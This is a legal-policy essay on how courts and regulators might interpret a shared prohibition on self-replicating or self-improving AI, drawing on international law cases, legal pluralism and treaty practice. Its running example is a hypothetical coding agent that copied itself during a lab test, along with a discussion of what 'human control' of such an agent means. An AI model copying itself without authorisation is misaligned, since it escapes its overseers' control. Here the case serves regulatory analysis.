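A recommendation could carry more weight than this suggests. Under the International Law Commission's conclusions, a decision of such a conference counts as a subsequent agreement if it expresses the parties' agreement in substance, whatever its form. A recommendation that every party supported could therefore influence courts that interpret the convention, though one that passed over a party's objection would carry less weight. The convention sets no voting rule for recommendations, so the Conference will presumably have to set one in its rules of procedure, which it must adopt by consensus.

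The larger problem is that the convention contains no common prohibition for the Conference to interpret. Article 16 requires each party only to assess whether it needs a ban or moratorium on uses that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Two governments could therefore reach opposite conclusions about emotion recognition at work and both comply. The explanatory report also leaves each party to define when an AI system has "substantially informed" a decision, the condition that triggers a duty to give information to the people affected.

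Even if the parties added the self-replication ban, the convention's scope would exclude many of the relevant systems. It does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The coding agent copied itself in a laboratory test, so its maker could argue that the convention did not apply.

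The convention is also not in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from members of the Council of Europe. In October 2026 the Dutch government's treaty database entry, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, listed 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain and Japan, but only one ratification, which the EU had made on 15 May (Council of Europe, 2026). The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so three members still have to ratify, along with one other signatory, whether or not it is a member. The European Commission's proposal for joining, which EU Monitor reproduces, treats the EU alone as the party. The governments of its member states would have to agree on a common EU position before the Conference discussed any interpretation. China has not signed, and since it did not help to negotiate the convention,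 it could join only with the consent of all the parties.

The convention may be more useful as a foundation. Its preamble allows for further instruments on specific issues, so states could add a protocol that set actual red lines and gave the Conference power to issue binding interpretations of them. Only states that joined the protocol would need to accept that power.

### A joint interpretation of the self-replication ban

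Suppose thirty states had adopted the self-replication ban in a treaty with a clause like NAFTA's Article 1131(2). After the dispute over the coding agent, their ministers might issue this statement:

> A system is "capable" of replicating or improving itself if it does so in a test with its safeguards switched off, whatever safeguards the released version has. Authorisation is "explicit" only if a person approves the specific copy or change before the system makes it.

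The first sentence follows the safety institute's reading, so the market regulator could no longer clear the agent by pointing to the safeguards in the version on sale. The second sentence requires a person to approve each copy or change. This rules out the industry ministry's argument that customers authorised every future update when they signed up, as well as the reading that a licence to build the system is enough. All three bodies would have to treat the agent as forbidden.

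Both sentences could probably be defended as interpretations of the treaty rather than disguised amendments. "Capable" can naturally include suppressed abilities, and "explicit" can naturally mean specific. Requiring prior approval of a change is also easy to defend, since authorisation usually comes before the act.

Other cases would remain difficult. Developers often train a model to refuse certain requests, and it is unclear whether testers would have to undo that training before the model's safeguards counted as switched off. A person might approve ten thousand changes with one click, and regulators could disagree about whether that approval was specific. The statement also doesn't define "significantly", so regulators could disagree about a system that improved itself only slightly and never copied itself. In the NAFTA note, the ministers guarded against one misuse of such gaps by declaring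 that their silence on other questions did not indicate disagreement.

The ministers could define "significantly" the way the WTO's members defined a "reasonable interval", for example as normally a gain of more than five percentage points a year on a particular programming test. That would give companies a figure to plan around. The definition would need regular revision, though, because a system that already scores 97% on a test cannot gain another five points.

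## The case for accepting several readings

Legal pluralists argue that several bodies can interpret the same rule without any of them having the last word. Medicine works in a similar way. Patients often seek second opinions, and few people think medicine would improve if one doctor's diagnosis bound all the others. Critics of pluralism reply that a patient who dislikes a diagnosis can keep visiting doctors until one gives a more welcome answer.

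Pluralists tend to treat three claims as one: that disagreement between interpreters may be unavoidable, that allowing it may be fairer than letting one body decide for everyone, and that it may produce better rules because people can try out different readings and compare the results. Someone could accept any one of these claims and reject the other two.

### Is disagreement unavoidable?

A single act can have effects in many countries, and each may claim the right to judge it. *Global Legal Pluralism* (Berman, 2007) gives the example of Yahoo!, whose auction sites let people in France find Nazi memorabilia, in violation of French law. In 2000 a Paris court asserted jurisdiction over the company, and Yahoo! objected that the US Constitution protected it. Either French law would govern an American website, or American free speech law would in effect govern what people could see in France.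 The case involved two conflicting laws rather than two readings of one law, but jurisdictions would still overlap under a shared prohibition. A coding agent sold online from California would come before regulators wherever customers used it.

Courts also disagree because governments created them for different purposes. Martti Koskenniemi, who later led the International Law Commission's study, and Päivi Leino argued in *Fragmentation of International Law? Postmodern Anxieties* (2002) that conflicts over jurisdiction reflect different political priorities. They doubted that administrative coordination could remove these conflicts.

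Koskenniemi and Leino were also suspicious of the people raising the alarm, such as the presidents of the International Court of Justice who wanted other tribunals to consult it. In 1997 a former president, Robert Jennings, had complained that the Court was "increasingly cut off" from a growing part of international law, as human rights and environmental cases went elsewhere. Koskenniemi and Leino concluded that the judges worried less about coherence in the abstract than about the decline of traditional diplomatic law and of their Court's privileged place in it. This is plausible, but the judges could have had a stake in the matter and still been right, and one of the presidents, Gilbert Guillaume, had cited actual conflicts between courts.

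States can avoid disagreement by accepting a common court, as the EU's members have done for the AI Act. Even if disagreement were inevitable, that would not be a reason to favour it.

### Why no level of law has the best claim

In *The case for pluralism in postnational law*, first circulated as a working paper in 2009, Nico Krisch argues that pluralism is worth defending, not merely tolerating. He uses "postnational law" to mean law in a world where national, regional and global rules apply to the same conduct.

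Krisch argues that each level has a serious claim to the last word and a serious defect. National democracy allows the fullest public debate, but it gives no vote to foreigners whom its decisions affect. Global institutions can include everyone, but they are too remote from individuals for effective public participation. Regional bodies such as the EU share the strengths and weaknesses of both. If none has a clearly better claim, it is hard to justify letting one overrule the rest. Giving every level a veto would cause deadlock. Krisch would therefore leave the question of final authority open, so that each level can challenge the others but none can dictate to them. This resembles the checks and balances in a national constitution, except that no constitution stands above the competing bodies.

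If an industry ministry cleared the coding agent, it would expose people in neighbouring countries to its risks, though they did not elect the ministry's government. If an international inspectorate banned the agent, it would overrule an elected government, and voters could not remove the inspectors. On Krisch's view, neither body's decision should automatically prevail.

He also thinks that individuals can benefit when courts refuse to defer to other bodies, as in *Kadi*. The UN Security Council had listed Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman, as a suspected supporter of terrorism, and the EU froze his assets. In 2005 the EU's lower court gave the Security Council's decision precedence and Kadi's rights only limited protection. In 2008 the Court of Justice rejected that precedence, applied the EU's own fundamental rights, and ruled for Kadi. The following year, under pressure from such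 challenges, the Security Council created an ombudsperson to review requests for removal from the list. Had the court deferred, the Security Council would have been under less pressure to change its procedure.

Krisch thinks some interpreters deserve more respect than others, depending on how far the public participates in their work and how they treat the people their decisions affect. He criticises the Basel Committee, a group of banking supervisors, for drawing up financial rules for the rest of the world. By the same standard, countries outside the ten-member network of AI institutes would have little reason to accept its reading of a global prohibition.

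Krisch's deeper reason for pluralism is that citizens should decide which political communities they belong to, and many feel they belong to several. In a 1999 poll, 73% of Americans considered themselves citizens of the world as well as of the United States. In a 2007 survey of 16 countries, between 26% and 78% of respondents agreed that their country should be more willing to decide matters within the UN, even if it didn't always get its first choice. Krisch warns against reading too much into such figures, and they don't show whom people would trust to interpret a ban on self-replicating software.

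### Dialogue and its limits

In *International Legal Pluralism*, Burke-White (2005) rejects the word "fragmentation" and argues that international law is becoming a pluralist system, which can strengthen its rules and institutions. Berman suggests how this could happen, because he sees conflict as a source of alternative ideas and an occasion for communities to argue with each other. He wants decision makers to defer to other communities' rules when they can and to explain why when they can't. An AI regulator could adopt this duty now without giving up any power. If the Danish agency banned the training headset, it would have to explain why it rejected the European Commission's allowance, and a court or another regulator could then respond to those reasons.

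But dialogue only works if the other side is willing to listen. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had denied Mexican prisoners their right to contact their consulate. American courts had no enforceable duty to follow the ruling, but a court in Oklahoma halted one prisoner's execution and ordered a hearing. Texas executed another, José Medellín, in 2008.

Krisch's critics also object that pluralism leaves people unsure which rule will decide their case. He replies that final courts are unpredictable in hard cases too, and that most legal certainty comes from the settled habits of institutions. This is true, but a final court can at least end the uncertainty. Daniel Halberstam, discussing Krisch's book on the subject for the law blog Opinio Juris, called the argument "cautious to a fault" and wondered how strong the case for radical pluralism was. Krisch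 does concede a lot, and his chapter concludes only that pluralism "may be the best option we have".

### Learning by comparison

The claim that several readings lead to better rules draws heavily on the work of the political theorist Charles Sabel. As Krisch summarises it, loose networks with revisable rules learn faster than rigid hierarchies, especially when conditions vary and knowledge changes quickly. A fixed settlement can remain in place after the circumstances that justified it have changed. For example, each American state has two senators, an arrangement that was easier to defend in the eighteenth century, when the states differed much less in population.

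AI seems well suited to this kind of learning. If Sweden allowed the training headset and Denmark banned it, researchers could compare complaints and staff turnover in Malmö and Copenhagen after two years. A single reading adopted today would rule out that comparison. But the learning happens only if somebody collects the results and the authorities are willing to change their minds. Krisch admits that flexibility helps only under certain conditions, since rules that are easy to improve are also easy to make worse. The mistakes must also be survivable, which is a reasonable assumption about headsets but not about systems that can copy themselves.

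### How fragmentation can serve powerful states

In the most important reply to the pluralists, *The Empire's New Clothes*, Benvenisti and Downs (2007) argue that fragmentation is partly a strategy powerful states use to keep their dominance while avoiding responsibility for the results.

Their argument depends on logrolling, the trading of support across issues. Suppose one small country most wants a ban on emotion recognition, another wants a ban on fake intimate images, and a third wants access to computing power. They can promise to back each other and bargain as a bloc in a forum that covers all three subjects. If each subject has its own treaty and institution, each country faces the great powers with fewer allies. Weaker states lose more from this separation because they are numerous and diverse, so they rarely agree on any one issue.

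Powerful states can also abandon, or threaten to abandon, an institution that becomes too sympathetic to weaker ones. Because the resulting disorder looks accidental, nobody is held responsible for it. Benvenisti and Downs identify several practices that maintain it, including narrow agreements, one-off negotiations, and courts and secretariats with little independence. International AI summits, which move from host to host and produce non-binding declarations, fit this description fairly well.

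This argument mainly weakens the claim that pluralism is fairer. Krisch values open questions of authority because they give weak actors room to resist, but the same openness gives strong actors several ways to avoid constraints. The argument also weakens the claim that pluralism is inevitable, since states could undo some of the fragmentation they designed, although Benvenisti and Downs accept that much of the early post-war fragmentation was unavoidable. It hardly affects the claim about learning, because countries can compare two readings whatever motives produced them.

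Krisch replies in Opinio Juris' *LJIL Symposium Vol 25-2* (2012) that a unified order would have the same flaw. Those with the power to get the rest to agree largely shape any institution to suit their own interests, so a global constitution would be "hegemonic" too. The Security Council, where the main victors of 1945 still hold vetoes, supports his point.

The World Trade Organization's record supports both sides, because it shows that a central interpreter can help weak states, but only as long as strong ones tolerate it. Indonesia won part of its case against the American ban on clove cigarettes because a common tribunal, the Appellate Body, could rule against the United States. But the United States later blocked appointments to the Appellate Body, which has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019.

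### One AI body or many

In 2018 Canada and France proposed an international panel on AI, which the United States blocked at the G7 the following year. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) draws on the history of trade, environmental and other regimes to compare a single global institution for AI with a patchwork of bodies. It uses six criteria and treats centralisation as a matter of degree.

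| Criterion | Favours | Reasoning and precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Political power | Central body | Concentrated authority carries weight. Fear of conflict with WTO rules led environmental negotiators to avoid trade measures. |
| Efficiency and participation | Central body | One body means fewer meetings and less duplication. Hundreds of environmental agreements strain poorer countries' resources. |
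| Slowness and brittleness | Several bodies | Large negotiations drag on, and a single institution may adapt badly or fall under the influence of industry. |
| Breadth versus depth | Several bodies | Strict rules deter members. Negotiators weakened the Paris climate agreement so that the United States could join. |
| Forum shopping | Either | Rich states moved intellectual property talks to friendlier bodies, but campaigners used a new forum to get landmines banned. |
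| Policy coordination | Either | One body can prevent contradictions, but separate bodies sometimes align themselves, as trade regimes did over decades. |

Poor coordination can cause serious problems. The Montreal Protocol, a treaty to protect the ozone layer, encouraged countries to replace ozone-depleting chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons. These turned out to be a problem for climate policy because they are potent greenhouse gases, and governments took decades to agree on an amendment. But centralised negotiation is also slow. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to cut tariffs by 26%. In the trade round that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to cut them by 38%.

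Cihon and colleagues thought a well-designed central body with a coherent set of issues could be beneficial, but that locking in a bad one could be "a fate worse than fragmentation". They expected fragmentation to persist for now and recommended monitoring whether different bodies' rules contradict each other, whether the bodies take steps to complement one another, and whether they fill gaps on their own initiative.

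These criteria apply a little differently to interpretation, because a regime can centralise it while leaving most enforcement dispersed, as the EU does under the AI Act. This saves less money than having a single regulator, but keeps much of a single regulator's brittleness.

### What the UN has centralised since

The United Nations now has its own scientific panel, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 experts come from different regions and disciplines, according to Digital Watch's *Keynote-António Guterres* (2026). The panel's companion is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for governments that also involves companies, researchers and civil society. UN Secretary-General António Guterres called the UN "the world's principal venue" for collective attention to AI when he launched the Dialogue in September 2025.

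UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’* reports that the panel warned in June 2026 that AI could "cause catastrophic harm". The first Dialogue took place in Geneva that July. The *Miami Herald* reported that it was meant to discuss how to set rules, not to produce a treaty. The second Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027 (UN India), and the panel plans a fuller report that year.

Pressure for something firmer grew in the autumn. In September Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, called for international red lines and asked of AI governance, "where is the action?" (Stanciuc, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, 2026). On 23 November, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados, Guterres urged governments to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year and to set up independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI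 risks worldwide*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that countries should agree on common baselines for the most advanced systems and common methods for evaluating and verifying their risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). His term ends on 31 December, so his successor will have to press governments to meet the deadline.

So far the UN has centralised evidence and discussion, but not authority. The panel could report how often coding agents copy themselves in tests with their safeguards off, but it could not decide whether a system that does so counts as "capable" of replication under a ban. Common test methods would help when institutes get different scores from the same model, but institutes with identical scores could still interpret the ban differently.

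Coordination has improved by the standards Cihon and colleagues proposed, since governments now share a forum and some of their institutes test models together. Gaps have been slower to close, and no global treaty yet contains an AI red line. Contradictions have appeared even within the EU, where the Commission's guidelines and the Danish guidance differ on the training headset.

The Barbados summit offered weaker states a chance to bargain across issues, which Benvenisti and Downs would recognise as useful to them. According to Xinhua, participants sought support for an international initiative to keep advanced AI under human control and proposed shared regional pools of computing power. If negotiators kept both subjects in one framework, countries without leading AI companies could trade support on one for concessions on the other. They could also bargain together over who interprets the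 rules.

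## Whether international courts drift apart on a shared rule

International courts have interpreted the same rules for decades, so their record is evidence of how separate interpreters behave. The standard example of courts diverging concerns governments that support armed groups. A state is responsible for what its own soldiers do. If it arms and pays foreign rebels who then murder their prisoners, a court may have to decide whether the murders also count as the state's acts. Under customary law, the murders count if the rebels acted on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. Two courts in The Hague have set different tests for control, and Koskenniemi used their disagreement to illustrate conflicting interpretations of general law.

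### The contras and effective control

In the 1980s the United States backed the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government. Nicaragua sued, arguing among other things that the US was responsible for killings, torture and kidnappings by the contras.

In *Case Concerning Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1986), the International Court of Justice considered two ways of attributing the contras' acts to the US. If the contras had depended completely on the US, the court would have treated them as part of the American state and everything they did in that role as American conduct. The evidence did not show such dependence. The US could still have been responsible for particular abuses, but only if it had "effective control of the military or paramilitary operations" in which they occurred. Paying, training and equipping the contras did not amount to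 effective control, nor did helping to choose their targets and plan their operations.

The US still lost much of the case. Its own officials had armed and trained the contras, so it was responsible for breaking the bans on using force and on intervening in another state's affairs. The strict test only spared it responsibility for what the contras themselves did.

### Tadić and overall control

The second court, the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), tried individuals, including Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb accused of crimes against civilians around the town of Prijedor. The tribunal could convict him of "grave breaches" of the Geneva Conventions only if the war was international. The trial judges saw it as a war among Bosnians by that stage, so they acquitted him on those charges.

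In the ICTY's *Prosecutor v. Duško Tadić* (1999), the appeals judges disagreed. They reasoned that the war was international if the Bosnian Serb army belonged to the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia, then made up of Serbia and Montenegro. That depended on how much Yugoslavia controlled the army. The law of war contained no measure of control, so the judges borrowed one from the law on state responsibility, which led them to *Nicaragua*.

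The prosecution argued that *Nicaragua* was irrelevant because it concerned a state's responsibility, whereas the tribunal had to classify a war in order to try a person. The judges rejected this argument because, they said, a court in either situation has to decide whether people without official status acted for a state, so the conditions must logically be the same. Their reasoning put the tribunal's rule in direct conflict with the one in *Nicaragua*, when the two rules could have covered separate subjects.

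The appeals judges departed from *Nicaragua* partly because of the rule's purpose, which is to stop states from acting through other people and then disowning them. They also relied on earlier decisions, which they read as requiring specific instructions when a state used private individuals, but not when it used organised armed groups. For a group with a chain of command, they therefore required only "overall control". Under this test, the state must coordinate the group's military activity or help to plan it in general, in addition to financing, training and equipping the group, but it need not order any particular act. Yugoslavia met this test. The ICTY's press release, *Tadic Case* (1999), announced that the judges had found Tadić guilty on nine more counts.

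### One massacre, two results

Suppose a government gives a rebel army rifles, pays its officers and trains its recruits. The government's generals help the rebels plan a spring offensive, during which a rebel unit captures a village and shoots forty prisoners. Nobody in the government ordered the shootings or directed the unit. The rebels have their own political leaders, who sometimes reject the government's advice, so the rebels do not depend completely on the government.

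| Fact | Effective control | Overall control |
|---|---|---|
| Rifles, pay and training | Not enough | Not enough alone |
| Help in planning the offensive | Still not enough | Enough, together with the support above |
| No orders or direction for the shootings | Decisive | Irrelevant |
| Is the state responsible for the shootings? | No | Yes |

The tests give the same result at either extreme. The state would be responsible under both if a government officer had ordered the shootings, and under neither if the government had only sent rifles and money. The courts disagree only about cases in between, but a government that fights through others has good reason to stay in that range, because there it can influence a war without leaving evidence of orders.

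### The genocide judgment

The International Court of Justice responded to the Yugoslavia tribunal in 2007. Bosnia had sued Yugoslavia, and by then Serbia had taken Yugoslavia's place in the case. It was the first time one country had sued another for breaching the Genocide Convention, according to Morgan-Foster and Savoie (2007) in *World Court finds Serbia Responsible for Breaches of Genocide Convention*. Bosnian Serb forces had killed more than 7,000 Bosnian Muslims at Srebrenica in July 1995. Yugoslavia had given the Bosnian Serbs substantial financial support and paid the salaries of some of their officers.

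Bosnia asked the judges to assess control over the whole campaign, because genocide can consist of many separate acts. The International Court of Justice (2007) refused, holding that the rules for attributing conduct to a state are the same for every kind of wrongful act unless a special rule provides otherwise. The state must have given instructions for each operation in which the violations occurred, or had effective control over that operation.

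The Court also gave two reasons for not following *Tadić*. First, the tribunal had jurisdiction only over individuals and did not need to rule on state responsibility. Second, the overall control test stretched the connection between a state's organs and its responsibility "almost to breaking point", because a state should answer only for its own conduct. The Court said the test might well be suitable for deciding whether a war is international, but took no position on that.

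The International Court of Justice did not attribute the genocide to Serbia because Bosnia had not proved that Belgrade ordered or controlled the massacre. But the judges held, by twelve votes to three, that Serbia had violated its duty to prevent genocide. The Court's *Summary of the Judgment of 26 February 2007* (2007) explains that this duty depended on Belgrade's influence over the Bosnian Serbs, which Belgrade had not tried to use.

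The choice of test still affected Bosnia's claim for compensation. The Court ordered no compensation for Serbia's failure to prevent the genocide, because it could not establish that Serbian efforts would have averted the killings. Bosnia's claim would have been much stronger if the Court had attributed the killings themselves to Serbia. In his dissent, the Court's vice-president, Awn Al-Khasawneh, argued that overall control was the right test where a state and an armed group share an ethnicity and a criminal purpose.

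Even under the overall control test, the result might have been the same. Bosnia would have had to prove that Belgrade had such control in July 1995, about three years after the events in *Tadić*. The judges noted that by then Belgrade and the Bosnian Serb leaders had begun to disagree about strategy.

### Cassese's defence of Tadić

In *The Nicaragua and Tadić Tests Revisited in Light of the ICJ Judgment*, Cassese (2007) attacked the Court's answer. He had been one of the five appeals judges in *Tadić*, so he was defending his own work, but his main criticism is strong. Customary law rests on state practice, but the judges in *Nicaragua* cited none for their test. The International Law Commission then relied on *Nicaragua* when it drafted its article on control, and in 2007 the Court cited that article as evidence of custom, in which Cassese found "a tinge of oracularity".

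He also rejected the suggestion that the two tests serve different purposes. The tribunal had expressly applied the law of state responsibility, so in his view a critic had to show that it had misread that law. He feared that the strict test would protect governments that sponsor militias or terrorists, because outsiders can rarely prove who ordered a particular attack.

Cassese's own evidence of practice is mixed. In 2000 a UN working group on arbitrary detention, a panel of experts rather than a court, used the overall control test to conclude that the South Lebanon Army was acting for Israel at a prison in Khiam. Cassese relied more on the European Court of Human Rights, which had held Turkey responsible for violations by the local administration in northern Cyprus. The legal scholar Marko Milanović had already objected that such cases concern a state's jurisdiction, meaning whether it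 owes people rights under the European Convention at all. Cassese replied that the judges also had to attribute the violations to somebody, but conceded that they had inferred Turkey's control over the local authorities from its control over the territory.

The human rights court later undermined his argument. In *Catan v. Moldova and Russia* (2012), a case about schools in the breakaway region of Transdniestria, Russia argued that the court should use the strict test from the genocide judgment. The judges answered that their test for jurisdiction had never been the same as the test for responsibility under general international law. Confusingly, they often call their own test "effective control" too, but they mean control of an area rather than of an armed operation.

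### Divided by subject

Since 2007, courts have mostly used the two tests for different subjects, so a lawyer can now usually predict which one a court will apply. The International Criminal Court used overall control to classify the fighting in eastern Congo when it convicted Thomas Lubanga, a militia leader who had recruited child soldiers, in 2012. The Yugoslavia tribunal also kept using overall control until the tribunal closed in 2017. The International Court of Justice has kept effective control for state responsibility, as did the arbitrators in *Jan de Nul v. Egypt*, a 2008 investment case about dredging in the Suez Canal.

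Mohamed Shahabuddeen, who presided over the *Tadić* appeal, had proposed something close to this division in a separate opinion. He thought the tribunal only had to decide whether Yugoslavia was using force through the Bosnian Serbs, not whether it was responsible for their crimes. If his colleagues had agreed, the famous conflict between the courts might not have arisen.

The division is workable but does not resolve the original disagreement. The *Tadić* majority held that one test must serve both purposes, and no higher court could overrule it. The division is also awkward because a court can treat a rebel army as a foreign state's army when it classifies the war but not when victims seek compensation from that state. One defence is that classifying a war as international brings more of the Geneva Conventions into force, so a loose test for classification protects more people, while a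 loose test for responsibility could make a state pay for crimes it neither ordered nor knew about. But that is a policy argument, and Cassese was right that the Court needed evidence of practice to support it.

### How often courts disagree

The most famous disagreement between international courts, over what counts as control, is a poor basis for judging them. The genocide judgment also contains a large area of agreement between the same two courts, including on what genocide is. The International Court of Justice wrote that it attached "the utmost importance" to the tribunal's factual and legal findings on the guilt of individuals, and it followed the tribunal in treating the Srebrenica massacre as genocide.

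Jonathan Charney, an American scholar of international law, made the best-known early attempt to examine the whole record. In lectures at the Hague Academy of International Law in 1998, he surveyed the work of international tribunals in the 1990s to find out whether they were applying one coherent body of law. He compared how they treated general doctrines, including the law of treaties, state responsibility, nationality and maritime boundaries. *An Appreciation of Jonathan I. Charney* (Damrosch, 2003) reports that Charney concluded that having many different tribunals was healthy and did not threaten the law's universality. He thought that experiment and dialogue could improve the law, and that more forums made states likelier to settle their disputes in light of it, even without a ruling. He still warned litigants and judges to avoid actions that might fragment the system.

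Later cases both supported and qualified Charney's findings. In 2012 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea decided its first maritime boundary case, between Bangladesh and Myanmar. It could have devised its own method but adopted the three-step one that the International Court of Justice had set out three years earlier. But Charney had also listed state responsibility as an area of broad agreement, and the *Tadić* appeals judges broke with *Nicaragua* the year after his lectures. A survey of past cases could not have predicted that, because the second court had not yet had to decide the point.

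Other scholars have been similarly optimistic, using different methods. Rao's *Multiple International Judicial Forums* explains the new tribunals as a functional need of a growing legal community, which is more an argument about why they exist than a test of whether they agree. *A Farewell to Fragmentation*, a 2015 collection edited by Andenas and Bjorge, brings together essays on convergence among courts, with the International Court of Justice at the centre. Two contributors, Christopher Greenwood and Antônio Augusto Cançado Trindade, were judges of that Court at the time, so they knew its work well but had an interest in its central place. The editors and contributors also chose which topics to cover, so nobody can calculate a rate of disagreement from the essays.

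Another contributor, Philippa Webb, had used a more demanding method in a 2013 book. She traced genocide, immunities and the use of force through several courts' case law, and attributed differences to the identity of the court, the substance of the law and the judges' procedures. *Tadić* fits this explanation well, because a criminal tribunal needed a test of control to apply a charge to one man, while the International Court of Justice needed one to hold a state responsible.

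These studies are good evidence that courts usually agree on general doctrines. They are weaker evidence of how often courts disagree when a rule is open to several readings, because a count of all decisions includes many in which the law was already clear. They also concern courts that publish their reasons and whose judges read each other's rulings. Regulators that interpret an AI prohibition in unpublished decisions would have much less chance to notice that their interpretations were diverging.

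### An analogy with human control of AI

Bodies that interpret AI rules could also use the word "control" to answer different questions. Suppose a treaty required AI agents to remain "under human control". The coding agent's maker trained it, supplied its computers and set its general goals, but nobody told it to copy itself. A licensing body might find that the agent was under human control because people supervised it and could shut it down. A court deciding who was responsible for the copying might find that it was not, because nobody had directed that act. The findings would be compatible, but the company and its critics could each quote the one they preferred. Drafters could avoid much of this confusion by specifying whether people must control the system in general or approve particular acts, a distinction that also matters in talks on autonomous weapons.

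The analogy is limited because the contras remained responsible for their own crimes, so the strict test still left somebody to blame. An AI agent has no legal responsibility of its own, so if a court applied the strict test to its maker, there might be nobody to hold responsible for the copying. A duty to prevent harm, like the one Serbia breached, would help because a company can breach it without ordering anything.

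## Whether national courts can keep one meaning without a higher court

A company that wants to challenge an AI prohibition will usually go to a national court. If the prohibition comes from a treaty, judges in dozens of countries may have to interpret the same text with no common court to correct them, though they can read each other's judgments. National courts have applied treaties on sales, refugees and child abduction largely on their own for decades, which provides evidence of how well this works.

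### The sales convention

The UN Convention on Contracts for the International Sale of Goods (1980) governs many sales between businesses in its nearly one hundred member states. It has no court of its own. Article 7(1) requires interpreters to consider the convention's "international character" and the need for uniform application. Judges should therefore not assume that a term means what it means in their own commercial code, and most scholars infer that they should also consider foreign rulings. But judges need not follow those rulings, and they face no penalty for ignoring them all.

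Judges who want to comply have some help. UNCITRAL, the UN's trade law commission, has run a case database called CLOUT since 1988. Correspondents in each country summarise rulings on the convention and other UN commercial texts, and the UN translates the summaries into its six official languages. Since 2001 a private group of scholars, the CISG Advisory Council, has also published opinions on disputed points. It has no official status, so it can influence judges only by persuading them.

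These aids work against the "homeward trend", judges' habit of reading a treaty through their own domestic law. Under Article 39, for example, a buyer must complain about defective goods within "a reasonable time". German commercial law expects merchants to complain almost at once, and in 1989 a Stuttgart court held that a buyer of Italian shoes who had waited 16 days was too late. Germany's highest civil court later suggested that about a month could be reasonable, while Austria's supreme court proposed 14 days for inspecting the goods and complaining. In 2004 the Advisory Council advised against any fixed period. The German courts had moved away from their domestic rule by then, but a buyer who complained after three weeks could still expect to do better in Germany than in Austria.

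American judges have shown the same habit. In *Delchi Carrier v. Rotorex* (1995), a dispute over compressors for Italian air conditioners, a federal appeals court said that rulings on the American commercial code could guide it where the convention's wording was similar. It also said there was virtually no case law on the convention, although European courts had already applied it many times.

At the other extreme, a court in the Italian town of Vigevano cited about forty foreign rulings and arbitral awards in a single judgment in 2000. Scholars still mention it because it is so unusual. But citation counts are a poor measure of influence. A judge can decide a case first and then cite only the foreign rulings that support the decision. French courts traditionally cite no earlier cases at all, so their judgments don't show what the judges read.

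A treaty banning self-replicating AI would be prone to the homeward trend. Every legal system has its own rules on when a customer who clicks "accept" has agreed to something, and judges would naturally use those rules to decide whether the coding agent's customers had given "explicit" authorisation.

### *Adan* and the one true meaning

The 1951 Refugee Convention protects people with a well-founded fear of persecution for reasons such as race, religion or political opinion, but it doesn't specify who the persecutor must be. By the 1990s, most member states protected people fleeing armed groups that the government of their home country could not control. But French and German courts generally required the home state to be responsible for the persecution, at least by tolerating it.

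This difference came before the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, in *Adan and Aitseguer* (2000). Lul Adan had fled Somalia, which had no effective government, and Germany had refused her asylum. Hamid Aitseguer had come through France and feared an armed Islamist group in Algeria. Britain wanted to return Adan to Germany and Aitseguer to France, but its law allowed this only if those countries would not then send them home in breach of the convention.

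The judges held that the French and German reading was wrong, so the government could not return either person. Lord Steyn wrote that a national court must look for the treaty's international meaning without being influenced by its own legal culture, and that "there can only be one true meaning". He acknowledged that the International Court of Justice could settle such disagreements, but no state had ever asked it to.

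Lord Steyn's principle required British judges to look for the Refugee Convention's one true meaning, but it gave French and German judges no reason to accept the meaning the British found. They could have agreed with the principle and still believed that their own reading was the true one. The British Parliament also did not want its courts to keep checking other countries' readings. A 1999 law that covered later cases required courts to assume that EU members complied with the Convention.

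Legislation ended the disagreement. A 2004 EU directive recognised persecution by non-state groups when the state is unable or unwilling to protect the victim. France had changed its law shortly before, in anticipation, and Germany did so shortly afterwards. The British ruling may have added to the pressure on France and Germany, but the disagreement had persisted in the preceding years even though courts read each other's judgments.

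### *Abbott* and the child taken from Chile

Under the 1980 Hague Convention on child abduction, a country must normally return a child whom one parent has brought there in breach of the other parent's "rights of custody". A parent who has only a right to visit the child cannot demand a return.

In *Abbott v. Abbott* (2010), a mother had taken her son from Chile to Texas. Chilean courts had given her daily care of the boy and the father the right to visit him, but Chilean law also required the father's consent before she could take the boy abroad. The US Supreme Court had to decide whether this veto was a right of custody, a question on which American appeals courts had disagreed for a decade.

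The Court ruled for the father by six votes to three. The convention defines custody as including "the right to determine the child's place of residence", and a parent who can veto a move abroad at least helps to determine the country. The majority also gave considerable weight to foreign rulings, partly because Congress had recognised the need for a uniform international interpretation when it put the convention into American law. It found support in courts in England, Scotland, Israel, Austria, Germany, South Africa and Australia. It conceded that Canada's Supreme Court had suggested a narrower view and that French courts were divided. The dissenting justices thought the foreign decisions too varied to show a consensus.

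Courts have since moved closer on another term in the same convention, the child's "habitual residence". Some had focused on where the parents intended to live, others on the child's actual circumstances. The supreme courts of Britain (2013), Canada (2018) and the United States (2020) all adopted an approach in which judges consider the facts as a whole, and the Canadian and American judges cited the trend abroad. This is the best evidence that national courts can converge by reading each other's decisions, though a higher court helped. The British judges adopted the approach of the EU's Court of Justice, which bound them at the time on a related EU regulation.

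### Why child abduction was easier

The difference comes partly from the treaties' wording. The abduction convention defines custody and mentions the child's place of residence, so the American judges had a phrase to interpret. The Refugee Convention has no comparable definition of persecution.

Incentives probably matter more. A country that returns abducted children can hope that other countries will return its own, and a judge can't know whether the next case will involve a child taken into the country or out of it. Governments are more tempted to read the Refugee Convention narrowly, because people they refuse may seek asylum in a neighboring country. The abduction convention also has better channels between countries, including a case database, a network of judges and regular meetings of officials. An AI treaty could easily copy those channels.

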